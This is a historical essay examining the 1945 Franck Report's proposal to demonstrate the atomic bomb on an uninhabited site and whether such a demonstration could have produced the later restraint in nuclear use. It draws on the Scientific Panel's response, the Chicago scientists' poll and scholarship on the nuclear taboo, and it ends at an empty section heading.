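# Whether a bloodless atomic demonstration could have produced the restraint that followed Hiroshima

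## The proposal, the bombings and the restraint to be explained

The Franck Report is a memorandum that seven scientists in the American atomic bomb project addressed to their government in June 1945. They advised against first using the bomb in a surprise attack on Japan. They proposed that the United States first explode one on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance. The government did not take the advice. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki on 9 August, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

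Many people think the bombings caused the restraint that followed. *This Hiroshima Day, we are closer than ever to nuclear war* (2026), an anniversary editorial in the British newspaper Morning Star, gives the usual version of this view, that horror at the destruction of the two cities has so far been strong enough to prevent a repetition. If that is right, the bloodless demonstration the scientists proposed might have spared the two cities but also left the world without the memory that has held governments back. Or perhaps something else would have produced the same restraint.

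### The project, the proposal and the bombings

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the US Army, with British and Canadian help, built the first nuclear weapons. It began because the Americans feared that Germany, where scientists had discovered nuclear fission (the splitting of the atomic nucleus) in 1938, would have a bomb first. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, and the Department of Energy's *Dawn of the Atomic Era, 1945* describes its industrial base as comparable in size to the American car industry. Germany never built a bomb, and it surrendered two months before the first test explosion. By the time that test, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, the planners had turned to Japan.

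In May the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had set up the Interim Committee, eight senior officials including himself, to advise President Truman. According to the chronology in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Bombing of Nagasaki*, the committee recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. The physicist Arthur Compton took this news to the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, where scientists formed their own committee under James Franck. The other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Rabinowitch drafted the committee's report, dated 11 June, and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

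Franck carried the document to Washington the next day, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). On 16 June the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel (Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) concluded that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use. On 21 June the full committee reaffirmed its recommendation.

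On 26 July the Allies called on Japan to surrender, threatening "prompt and utter destruction" but not mentioning atomic weapons. Japan refused. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons of TNT and damaged or destroyed 70,000 of the city's 76,000 buildings. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August. The crew of the second bomber found their first target, Kokura, under cloud and smoke and bombed Nagasaki instead. On 10 August Japan offered to surrender if it could keep its emperor, and Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, a member of his cabinet, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender by radio on 15 August.

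Estimates of how many people the two bombs killed differ by a factor of about two. In *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) found that published figures cluster around a low and a high estimate. The low estimate is about 70,000 dead at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki, and comes from American government and military work in the 1940s. The high estimate is about 140,000 and 70,000, and comes from a 1977 recount in which Japanese and other scientists added groups that the first surveys had missed, among them Korean forced labourers and commuters. Wellerstein sees no good reason to average the two and advises writers to say whose number they are using.

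Nearly all these estimates count only deaths within several months, and longer periods give higher totals. The city of Hiroshima puts its own dead at 237,000, including later deaths from cancer, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (2014). The Department of Energy says the death toll for the two cities together may have been 300,000 or more. The choice between these figures matters little for a comparison with a demonstration meant to kill nobody.

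Few people expected the bombings to be the last. In 1960 the British writer C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some of the bombs would go off within ten years, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald recalls in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). At the height of the arms race in the 1980s, the world held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons, and armed forces had extensive plans for firing them. Wittner (2026), in *The Rulers of the Nuclear Powers Are Slow Learners*, puts the present total at about 12,100 warheads, held by nine states. Governments went on building the weapons by the tens of thousands, so the restraint to be explained is restraint in firing them.

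Tannenwald defines the use of a nuclear weapon as any dropping or launching of one except in a test, which excludes threats and alerts. By that definition, the explosion that the Franck committee proposed would not have counted as use.

### International control, which did not come

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wanted policy on the bomb to aim primarily at international control rather than non-use. They meant an agreement that would place atomic materials and plants under international supervision, and the demonstration was to create the best atmosphere for negotiating it. They sketched two forms of control. Resident inspectors could ration uranium ore at the mines, so that no country received enough to separate bomb material on a large scale. Or countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium. Either form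 would have required governments to give up some sovereignty, and the scientists thought a written promise without inspection would be worthless.

The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes governments' attempt to agree on international control of atomic energy, from December 1945, when the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission, to its collapse a year later. A panel of American consultants, with Oppenheimer as its physicist, drew up a plan for an international authority that would itself own or run the dangerous parts of the industry. Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946, adding punishments that no great power could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on the weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards, and refused to give up the veto.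 Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December. By early 1947 the plan had failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

This outcome fits the Franck committee's warning that a surprise attack would destroy the trust an agreement needed, but it is weak evidence that the warning was correct. According to the Department of Energy's account, the talks broke down over the veto, inspection and Soviet determination to have a bomb. None of these obstacles obviously depended on where the first American bomb had fallen. Limits on possession came only later and were partial. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets five keep theirs pending disarmament.

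International control and the non-use of atomic weapons therefore have to be judged separately. The bombings failed to bring international control but perhaps led to decades of non-use, and a demonstration could have done the same.

### Deterrence, taboo and tradition

The most familiar explanation of non-use is deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. This explains American and Soviet restraint well from about the late 1950s, when Soviet weapons began to threaten American territory. It is a poor explanation for the earlier years, when the United States had first a monopoly and then an overwhelming lead, and it explains little about wars against opponents without the bomb, such as the American wars in Vietnam and against Iraq in 1991, the British war in the Falklands, or the Soviet war in Afghanistan. These gaps were the starting point for Tannenwald's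 article *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), which preceded the book of the same name.

Tannenwald's own explanation adds a moral norm, the nuclear taboo. She defines it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first, based on the belief that such use is wrong. Non-use alone does not amount to a taboo, since eighty years could pass without a nuclear attack simply because leaders never found a good occasion for one. A taboo in the full sense is also taken for granted, so that people no longer weigh the forbidden option. Tannenwald grants that the early norm was nothing like this and only became so over time. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) adds that the taboo is a bright line, covering small battlefield weapons as well as city-destroying bombs.

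The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word for the non-use of nuclear weapons. In *Taboo or tradition?*, Paul (2010) argues that a taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states keep strategies that provide for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. He prefers the term "tradition of non-use". In his account, leaders deterred themselves because they understood how horrendous the effects of a nuclear attack would be and how it would damage the attacker's reputation, and the tradition grew out of that self-restraint. He gives the tradition only partial credit for non-use and thinks states could abandon it under enough pressure. CNDP India's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* defines a tradition as a practice that rests on repetition, precedent and reciprocity and ends with a single violation.

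Tannenwald lists other, practical explanations for the restraint, such as a shortage of bombs or of aircraft to carry them, and she concedes that sheer luck played a part. John Mueller, whose argument she discusses, holds that major war between industrialised countries was falling out of favour with or without nuclear weapons. If he is right, the way the bomb first appeared made little difference to the great powers.

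The best evidence for choosing among these explanations is in records of officials' private discussions of the bomb. Tannenwald reasons that if only material interests mattered, officials would talk about escalation, military usefulness and the number of bombs in stock. If there was a taboo, some of them would mention it, either because breaking it would have consequences ("our allies would be appalled") or as a reason in itself ("we don't do such things"). She also looks at who bore the burden of proof. In 1945 it fell on the few officials who doubted the wisdom of using the bomb. If a taboo developed afterwards, the burden should have shifted to those who wanted to use the bomb.

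I would not expect this test to separate

 taboo from tradition cleanly. An adviser who warns that allies would be appalled is reporting a taboo in Tannenwald's terms and a reputational cost in Paul's, and both scholars can cite the same memorandum. Only a refusal that ignores the costs altogether favours her over him. Deterrence is easier to test, because timing counts against it wherever leaders held back before an opponent could hit back. Tannenwald finds that the stalemate between the superpowers began to matter only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had already appeared.

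*Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, found that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judge it mostly by its military usefulness. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, about an imagined war against Iran that resembles Truman's dilemma in 1945. It found no general human attitude to nuclear use, since answers varied with context and personality. These results count against a strong taboo among ordinary people today, but they bear less on why presidents, who had actual weapons and allies to consider, held back in the 1950s.

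The effect a demonstration could have had depends on which explanation of the restraint is right. Fear of retaliation requires an armed opponent and a belief in the power of the weapons, and both could exist without anyone having died. Paul's account starts from knowledge of the weapons' effects, and an explosion over empty ground would have supplied some of that knowledge. Moral revulsion is the most likely of the three to have needed victims.

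### What it would mean for Hiroshima to have been necessary

Suppose a town puts up traffic lights a month after a driver kills a child at a junction. The death was necessary if the town would not have put up the lights without it. It was sufficient if it was enough by itself. It was only one contributor if it added to other pressures, such as a petition, a string of near misses and a council election. A contributor can matter a great deal and still be replaceable. A longer petition, for example, might have led the town to put up the lights the following year without anyone being killed.

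It is hard to believe that Hiroshima was enough to produce restraint. American officials knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet they considered using nuclear weapons several times in the 1950s, and President Eisenhower told reporters in 1955 that he saw them as usable like a bullet.

Whether the bombings were necessary for this restraint is harder to judge, because nobody can observe a 1945 without them. Tannenwald calls the taboo a necessary element in explaining non-use, but that would make Hiroshima necessary only if nothing else could have produced the taboo. The bombings may even have worked against restraint in one respect, by setting a precedent. Tannenwald notes that armies rarely leave a weapon unused once they have found it useful, and 80 per cent of Americans surveyed after the war approved of the attacks.

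The comparison is therefore between what happened and an alternative history in which the United States explodes an atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 before foreign witnesses on an uninhabited site, intending no deaths, and the war ends without an atomic attack on a city. The question is whether this would have made the use of nuclear weapons after August 1945 less likely, equally likely or more likely. It is a large assumption that the war would end this way, since Franck and colleagues themselves allowed for using the bomb on Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved.

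The question also has to be about likelihood, because the record of non-use is a single run of events. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of 81 years without it would still have been about 44 per cent (0.99^81). At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 8 per cent. The record may therefore reflect either low risk or luck, and a demonstration could have changed the yearly risk considerably without changing the outcome.

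The suspicion that a demonstration would have made later use of the bomb more likely dates from the proposal itself. When Compton forwarded the Franck Report in June 1945, he attached a note objecting that unless the bomb was used in the present war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next.

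## The argument of 1945 over showing the bomb without killing

Compton's note accompanied a sixteen-page report by Franck and colleagues, mostly about the years after the war. They gave little space to sparing Japanese lives. They wanted American cities to be safe from atomic attack in ten years' time, and they considered how the first bomb should be used with that aim in mind.

### From the failure of secrecy to a barren island

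The scientists first ruled out ways the United States might protect itself on its own. Secrecy would fail within a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the essentials. The British had shared in the wartime work, and the Russians had understood by 1940 what fission made possible. Cornering the world's uranium would also fail, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was almost bound to find some of its own. The scientists thought that building more bombs than anyone else would not help either, because an enemy who expected to be outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them off together. They could think of only one national defence, which was to scatter industry and people so widely that no 500 square miles of the country was worth destroying, and they admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult.

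They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to make up the American head start, and the first Soviet test came four years later. But they underestimated the bomb itself. They thought a weapon with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT might be possible by about 1955. The Nagasaki bomb, two months later, had a force of about 21,000 tons, according to Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents. The mistake weakened one of their arguments against bombing Japan, that the first bombs would be too small and inefficient to break its will to fight.

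The scientists behind the Franck Report believed that every government would want an agreement because no country could protect itself alone. Britain and France, with their people and factories crowded together, would be helpless in an atomic war, and even the Soviet Union, which had room to disperse, would dread losing Moscow and Leningrad. They concluded that only mistrust stood in the way. The whole case for a demonstration rests on the claim that every government would want an agreement, and the report offered little support for it beyond what each government stood to lose. A government can dread atomic war and still prefer its own bomb to a rival's promise, and the failure of the 1946 talks suggests that Stalin's did.

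The scientists thought trust was scarce, so they cared a great deal about how the world would first learn of the bomb. If the United States prepared the weapon in secret, released it without warning and then proposed that everyone give it up, other nations would find it hard to believe the Americans. The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Burr cites, points out that Truman's advisers also expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Soviet Union. The Chicago group feared that this shock would wreck any chance of a settlement. The advisers drew the opposite conclusion, and in May Stimson had written in his diary that the bomb would be the "master card" of American diplomacy.

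The scientists compared the bomb to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled in large quantities but not used. Recent polls had found the public against using gas even to speed victory over Japan. The scientists conceded that this feeling was partly irrational, because gas was no more inhuman than bombs and bullets. But they thought Americans might feel the same way about an atomic bomb once they knew what it did. They also used the comparison to answer the objection that Congress would want a return on the money it had spent on the bomb. They thought the public would understand that a country might prepare a weapon for use only in an extreme emergency.

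The first polls after the war went against the scientists. According to American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?*, Gallup found on 26 August 1945 that 85 per cent of Americans favoured the atomic strikes, while half opposed using gas even if it would have reduced American casualties. The aversion to gas was as strong as the scientists had supposed, but it did not extend to the new weapon. The poll does not quite refute them, because they had been writing about a public that knew the effects of the bomb and had yet to decide whether to use it. Gallup asked people eleven days after Hirohito's broadcast, when the bomb seemed to have just won the war.

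The demonstration was supposed to supply the missing trust. Once the Allied representatives had watched the explosion, America could tell them, "You see what weapon we had but did not use," and offer to renounce the bomb and join in supervising it. The strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, divides military demonstrations into those meant to convey an intention and those meant to convey a capability. The Franck committee needed to convey both. The intention was harder to convey, because anyone present could see that the bomb was powerful but would have had to trust that the Americans meant to give it up.

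The scientists left room for using the bomb on Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved, so that other governments would share the responsibility. Japan might first receive an ultimatum to surrender, or at least to evacuate a named region before the bomb destroyed it. But a country that renounced the weapon in front of its allies and asked them a few weeks later for permission to drop it on a city would have had trouble explaining itself, and the scientists did not discuss how it might do so.

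The Franck Report also described circumstances in which the United States should not demonstrate the bomb at all. It warned that the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". That risk was worth taking if an international agreement was likely to follow at once. If it was unlikely, even a bloodless explosion would harm American interests by revealing to every other government that the bomb worked. America was about to learn how to turn common uranium and thorium into bomb material, which would give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, it would do better to keep its rivals uncertain. The scientists saw two difficulties with silence. Congress might not fund further work on a weapon that nobody had seen, and if news leaked out, the secrecy would make other nations suspicious.

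The Franck Report proposed a demonstration as a step toward an international agreement, which did not come. It treated a demonstration followed by failed talks as one of the worse outcomes, because that would start an arms race it expected to end in war. The report does not explain how several armed and hostile states might leave their bombs unused for decades, so anyone who thinks a demonstration would have led to that restraint needs to explain how.

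For many years most readers knew the Franck Report only in a censored form. Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it in January 1946, and the Manhattan Project's officers required eight changes before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he had helped found, printed it in May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that several of the cuts had no technical justification. The officers removed the statement that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement. They changed a claim that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb to a thousand times, probably because the larger figure hinted at the hydrogen bomb. They also inked out one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only in 2014, from an original copy in the National Archives. In it the scientists feared that early, unannounced use might make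 other nations regard the United States as "a nascent Germany", although "nascent" is the one word Wellerstein is unsure of.

### The case that only use in war would warn the world

Compton disagreed with the Franck Report but urged Stimson to study it. In his covering note, he complained that the report left out the lives that using the bomb would probably save on balance. He added that without what he called a military demonstration it might be impossible to impress on the world "the need for national sacrifices in order to gain lasting security".

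The weakest point in the Franck committee's case was its assumption that governments would give up some of their sovereignty if they trusted one another. Compton doubted that they would do so unless something frightened them first, and he did not think an explosion in a desert would be frightening enough. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, other scientists on the project also feared that a demonstration would fail to convince the American people of the danger ahead.

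The physicist Edward Teller, who later led the push for the hydrogen bomb, reached a similar view from a different starting point. Szilard had asked him to oppose immediate military use, and Teller (1945) declined in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, written in early July. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, because the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely nations at war would use it, whatever agreements they had signed. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war, which meant giving people the facts and persuading them that they would not survive another one. For that purpose, he wrote, "actual combat use might even be the best thing."

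The sentence is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Teller gave more weight in the letter to ending secrecy, and he denied that scientists had any special right to decide how the government used what they had made. *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that he sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he believed they agreed on the main points. Teller eventually changed his mind about part of the letter. In his memoirs, more than fifty years later, he wrote that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman.

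James Conant, the chemist and Harvard president who sat on the Interim Committee, held most firmly that the bomb should be used in combat. His biographer Jennet Conant writes in *From Triumph to Terror* that his main argument was the need to prove its "devastating strength", so that nations would see that war had become too destructive. She adds that most of the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the bomb was designed, had come to accept the idea that it might end war itself.

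Conant was as anxious about the future as the Chicago scientists. In September 1944 he and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of war research, had warned Stimson of a global arms race and recommended international inspection. In November 1945, after the war, he told a Senate subcommittee that international control was the only line of defence against the bomb, as The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Raps Atom Secrecy* (1945) reported. In the same testimony he differed from the Franck committee on why armies had refrained from using gas. He said they had refrained because it was ineffective, and that its illegality had played no part. If he was right, the restraint over gas gave no reason to expect restraint over a weapon as effective as the atomic bomb.

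Oppenheimer wanted much the same future as Franck. In *Letter from J.R. Oppenheimer to Henry Stimson* (1945), written on behalf of the Scientific Panel two days after Japan's surrender, he said that no military defence against atomic weapons was in prospect and that American supremacy in them, even if it could be kept, would not protect the country. He wrote that the nation's safety could rest "only on making future wars impossible".

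Both camps expected the destruction of a city to appal the world, but they disagreed about where the revulsion would be directed. The Franck committee thought that people would turn against the United States, which would lose the trust it needed, while Compton, Conant and, more hesitantly, Teller thought that people would turn against war. The camps' goals also differed somewhat. The Chicago group hoped to remove one weapon while leaving the rest of international politics more or less as it was, which Teller thought was impossible.

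Later events did not bear out the case for combat use, at least as its supporters had put it. The destruction of two cities gave the world the warning that Compton wanted, but governments still refused the sacrifices it was meant to prompt, and wars continued. Teller's rule that nations will surely use a decisive weapon in any serious conflict fits badly with Vietnam, where the United States fought a long war without using nuclear weapons. Neither camp had forecast that countries would build large nuclear arsenals and not use them. People who now credit Hiroshima with teaching restraint are therefore making a different claim from the one that Compton and Conant made in 1945, and they need their own evidence for it. Compton's doubt about a desert explosion still stands, because the failure of the stronger warning to bring international control gives no reason to think that a milder one would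 have succeeded.

### How the question became one about Japan

The Franck Report was meant for Stimson, but when Franck brought it to Washington, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and he left it with an assistant. Nobody knows whether Stimson ever read it. His assistant George Harrison summarised its main arguments for him on 26 June, but by then the Interim Committee had twice recommended using the bomb without warning. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that he lived behind "a kind of soundproof wall".

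The proposal reached the Scientific Panel, which answered on 16 June in less than two pages. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) began with a seldom quoted recommendation. Before using the bomb, the United States should tell Britain, Russia, France and China that it had made progress on atomic weapons and might use them in this war, and should invite suggestions on how to cooperate. The panel then described a split among its colleagues. Some wanted a "purely technical demonstration" and hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others wanted immediate military use to save American lives, and cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel sided with the second group. It could propose no technical demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war", so it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

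The Franck committee proposed a demonstration as a way for the United States to reveal the bomb without ruining the chance of an agreement, not as a way to end the war. Yoshida and von Hippel (2016), in *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power*, point out that the panel changed the audience from the wartime allies to the Japanese government, and with it the purpose. The panel answered that no harmless explosion would make Japan surrender, which could be true without refuting the committee's argument. In Brodie's terms, the panel kept the display of capability but dropped the display of intention, on which the proposal depended.

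The panel had some reason for this. It also considered the effect on international relations, and said it had an obligation to help save American lives. A scheme that did nothing to end the war would have seemed a luxury in June 1945, with an invasion planned for 1 November. Still, the panel gave only half a sentence to the fear that use would damage later negotiations, and never said why that fear was mistaken.

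Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, wrote that the Interim Committee had considered a demonstration in an uninhabited area and rejected it as impractical. He argued that it was unlikely to make Japan surrender, and that nothing would have done more harm than a failed demonstration. The bomb might fail because a test on the ground in New Mexico could not prove that the mechanism for exploding it in mid-air would work when an aircraft dropped it. The United States also had no bombs to waste. According to the Army historian Louis Morton in *Foreign Affairs* (1957), James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, also worried that if the Americans announced a target in Japan, the Japanese would move prisoners of war there.

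These are good objections to a public explosion over Japan, but they are much weaker against the plan in the Franck Report. Engineers could have fired a bomb for Allied observers from a fixed position on the ground, as they did in New Mexico on 16 July, without dropping it from an aircraft. A dud would have been embarrassing, but it would not have stiffened Japanese resistance if no Japanese were present. The shortage of bombs would have lasted only weeks. Jennet Conant writes that another plutonium bomb would have been ready by 24 August, with perhaps three more in September. Waiting for them would have prolonged the war, and people would have died in the meantime, which is a serious objection. When Stimson gave the committee's reasons for rejecting a demonstration, he did not weigh these deaths against the fear that using the bomb would damage later negotiations, although he quoted the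 panel's mention of that fear.

Stimson's article also needs careful reading because he was defending a decision he had recommended. Conant had urged him to write it in answer to growing criticism of the bombings, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*. Stimson referred to a memorandum that "questioned using the bomb at all against the enemy", which misdescribes the Franck Report. He quoted the panel's second and third paragraphs in full but left out the first, about telling the Russians, French and Chinese. Soon afterwards, Conant repeated the argument about the dud to students in Texas, in Stimson's words, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Conant Warns Of Atom War In Waco Talk*. That report does not mention Conant's older argument about proving the bomb's strength to the world.

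Little survived of the panel's advice to consult the Allies. On 21 June the Interim Committee concluded that Truman should mention to the other leaders, at their conference in July, that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon against Japan, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It also recommended cancelling a clause of the wartime Quebec agreement that required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb on anyone else. This would have left no foreign government with a say in the bomb's use, whereas the Chicago scientists had wanted the approval of all the United Nations.

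The panel may have been less united than its report suggests. Only Oppenheimer signed it, on behalf of all four members. On 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, the physicist Karl Darrow wrote to his friend Lawrence to record that Lawrence had favoured a demonstration and had argued about it with the other scientists for about an hour. Lawrence partly disowned this account in his reply of 17 August. He thought the discussion had lasted perhaps ten minutes, and he remembered Oppenheimer arguing hardest that no demonstration would be convincing unless it destroyed a city.

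Neither letter is conclusive. Darrow wanted to protect his friend in case people later blamed the scientists, which gave him a motive to make the dissent sound stronger. Lawrence wrote just after Japan surrendered, when few people wanted to be remembered as opponents of the bomb. Both accounts agree that somebody raised the idea of a demonstration and that the scientists discussed it. Even an hour is a short time for such an important question.

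The panel's members wrote in June 1945 that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems of the bomb. Oppenheimer was blunter at a hearing in 1954, saying, "We didn't know beans about the military situation." They had not known whether Japan might surrender for other reasons, or whether an invasion was unavoidable. Oppenheimer had also told the Interim Committee to expect about 20,000 casualties from the bomb, a tenth of early estimates from Hiroshima.

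The panel was well qualified to work out how to stage a convincing demonstration, but nobody asked it to. Wellerstein remarks that the project's scientists spent enormous effort making the bomb deadlier and none finding out whether it could end the war without bloodshed. The panel's statement that it could propose no such demonstration therefore reflected only what four busy physicists could think of, and nobody had tested the idea.

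The clearest objection inside the government came from Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee. On 27 June he withdrew his support for attacking without warning and asked for a preliminary warning to Japan, so that the United States would keep its standing as a "great humanitarian nation". He did not ask for a demonstration. According to Burr's summary, the historian Barton Bernstein argues that Truman and his advisers considered the bomb a legitimate weapon and so saw no reason to look for alternatives.

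### What the Chicago scientists chose in July

In July Compton had his laboratory polled, and Daniels (1945) reported the count to him in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. Section chiefs showed five options to the members of their groups. Each member chose the option closest to their own view and put its number in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff voted, not counting two divisions that Daniels did not poll.

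| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the militarily most effective way to bring prompt surrender at least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
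| Withhold the bomb from military use but demonstrate its effects publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Morton counted about two-thirds of the voters as favouring a preliminary demonstration, and adding the second and third rows gives 72 per cent. But the most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", is ambiguous. It could mean bombing an isolated naval base, or bombing a city and then pausing, which is roughly what happened at Hiroshima. Compton had used the same phrase in his covering note to describe the wartime use he supported. The options that clearly describe a harmless first explosion drew 55 of the 150 votes, or 37 per cent. Even at the laboratory where the Franck Report was written, a bloodless demonstration was a minority choice unless some of the 69 who voted for a military demonstration had a bloodless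 one in mind.

The poll also used the panel's version of the question. The first three options are about getting Japan to surrender, and none of the five includes an audience of Allied governments or an offer of international control. A scientist who agreed with Franck on every point would have had to choose between a demonstration for the Japanese and a public one that ruled out military use. The results are evidence of how the staff felt about attacking without warning, but weak evidence of how many accepted the argument about trust.

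Morton describes the poll and a petition by Szilard before he comes to the panel, as though Stimson had passed them on for its advice, but both came about a month too late for that. Szilard's petition to the president, dated 17 July, the day after the test in New Mexico, gathered nearly 70 signatures in Chicago. The signers wrote that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified unless the United States first published its surrender terms in detail and gave Japan the chance to accept them. If Japan refused, the United States might "in certain circumstances" still have to use the bomb. The petition did not ask for a demonstration.

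The petition's signers warned that a nation that set the precedent of using atomic energy for destruction might bear the responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation", an argument the Franck Report had barely touched. Szilard expected that using the bomb once would make people more accepting of it, whereas Compton expected it would turn them against it. Truman had already left for the conference in Germany and never saw the petition.

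## What witnesses would have seen, and what might have followed

The bomb test in New Mexico on 16 July came close to being the demonstration that the Franck committee had asked for and lacked only the audience. Engineers fired a plutonium bomb on a 100-foot steel tower in remote desert, and it injured nobody. The Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, described the explosion to Stimson, who was in Germany with Truman. His report, *The Commanding General, Manhattan District Project (Groves) to the Secretary of War*, is the best guide to what Allied delegates would have seen.

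### The desert, the bay and the forest

People saw the flash as far as 180 miles away. A cloud rose to 41,000 feet in about five minutes. The explosion left a bare circle of ground 1,200 feet across and tore a 70-foot tower, built with forty tons of steel, from its concrete foundations half a mile away. Groves wrote that he no longer considered the Pentagon a safe shelter.

Delegates might have gone home impressed rather than appalled. General Thomas Farrell, who watched from 10,000 yards, called the effects "magnificent, beautiful, stupendous and terrifying", and Lawrence noticed an almost reverent hush among the observers around him. The memorandum's plainest expression of horror comes from an airport worker in Albuquerque, 120 miles away, who guessed that a few bombs had gone off and said how terrible it would be to have them drop on a city. Many of the desert observers had spent years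 on the project and were relieved that the bomb worked, so foreign visitors might have reacted differently.

Tokyo Bay is the site people mention most often for a demonstration to a Japanese audience. Wellerstein (2020) notes in *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs* that it was among the 17 places American planners considered in April 1945, although they were looking for large urban targets. The bay is about 15 kilometres across, and Yoshida and von Hippel calculate that a bomb could have exploded over the middle without damaging anything on land, though the blast might have hit some fishing boats. A burst high in the air would also have produced little local fallout, because the fireball would not have mixed with soil.

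The flash would have been brief. *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects*, a chapter in the technical handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, gives a formula for explosions in the lower atmosphere. The light peaks after about 0.0417 × W^0.44 seconds, where W is the force in thousands of tons of TNT. For 20,000 tons, the peak comes at 0.16 seconds, and the fireball has given off about 80 per cent of its heat and light after ten times as long, or 1.6 seconds. Yoshida and von Hippel put the peak at 1.5 seconds, roughly ten times too late. Groves (1945) was closer to the formula in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, where he expected the light at ten miles to equal a thousand suns for a few thousandths of a second, and only one or two suns by the end of the first second.

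The correction strengthens Yoshida and von Hippel's objection that few officials would have happened to be looking. But the fireball and cloud lasted longer than the flash. An officer 60 miles from the New Mexico test thought the ball of fire lasted about 15 seconds, and Lawrence could still make out the column of smoke half an hour later. A burst shortly before dawn would therefore have left a cloud for people in Tokyo to see that morning, but nothing for them to examine the next day. It would not have been entirely harmless, because the shore is less than five miles from the middle of the bay, and Groves expected anyone looking straight at the explosion to suffer temporary damage to their sight at ten miles or more.

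A demonstration over a forest would have left lasting evidence. Yoshida and von Hippel point to wooded mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo, where the bomb would have felled and burned trees over an area 3 kilometres in diameter. The flash would have been visible from the capital, and army officers could have driven out to measure the damage. Trees flattened by a meteor explosion in Siberia in 1908 were still lying there decades later. But few forests so close to a large city are empty, and a warning to evacuate one would have revived Byrnes's worry about prisoners of war.

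None of these sites could have shown what the bomb did to people. In his memorandum of 30 July, Groves expected heat to kill up to 2,000 feet away and gamma rays up to 3,500 feet, but such figures convey little of what burns and radiation sickness are like. Radiation sickness was common at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, a study by SCOPE, an international scientific committee. American Heritage describes an early public belief that the bomb brought a cleaner, quicker death than other weapons, which an explosion over trees or water would not have corrected.

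American planners also wanted the first use to be spectacular enough for the world to grasp its importance. Documents at the National Security Archive show that Oppenheimer favoured a "real target of built-up structures" for that reason. Engineers could have put up buildings in the desert and tethered animals among them, which would have shown more than a crater did. The Franck Report did not discuss such details.

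### Spare bombs and duds

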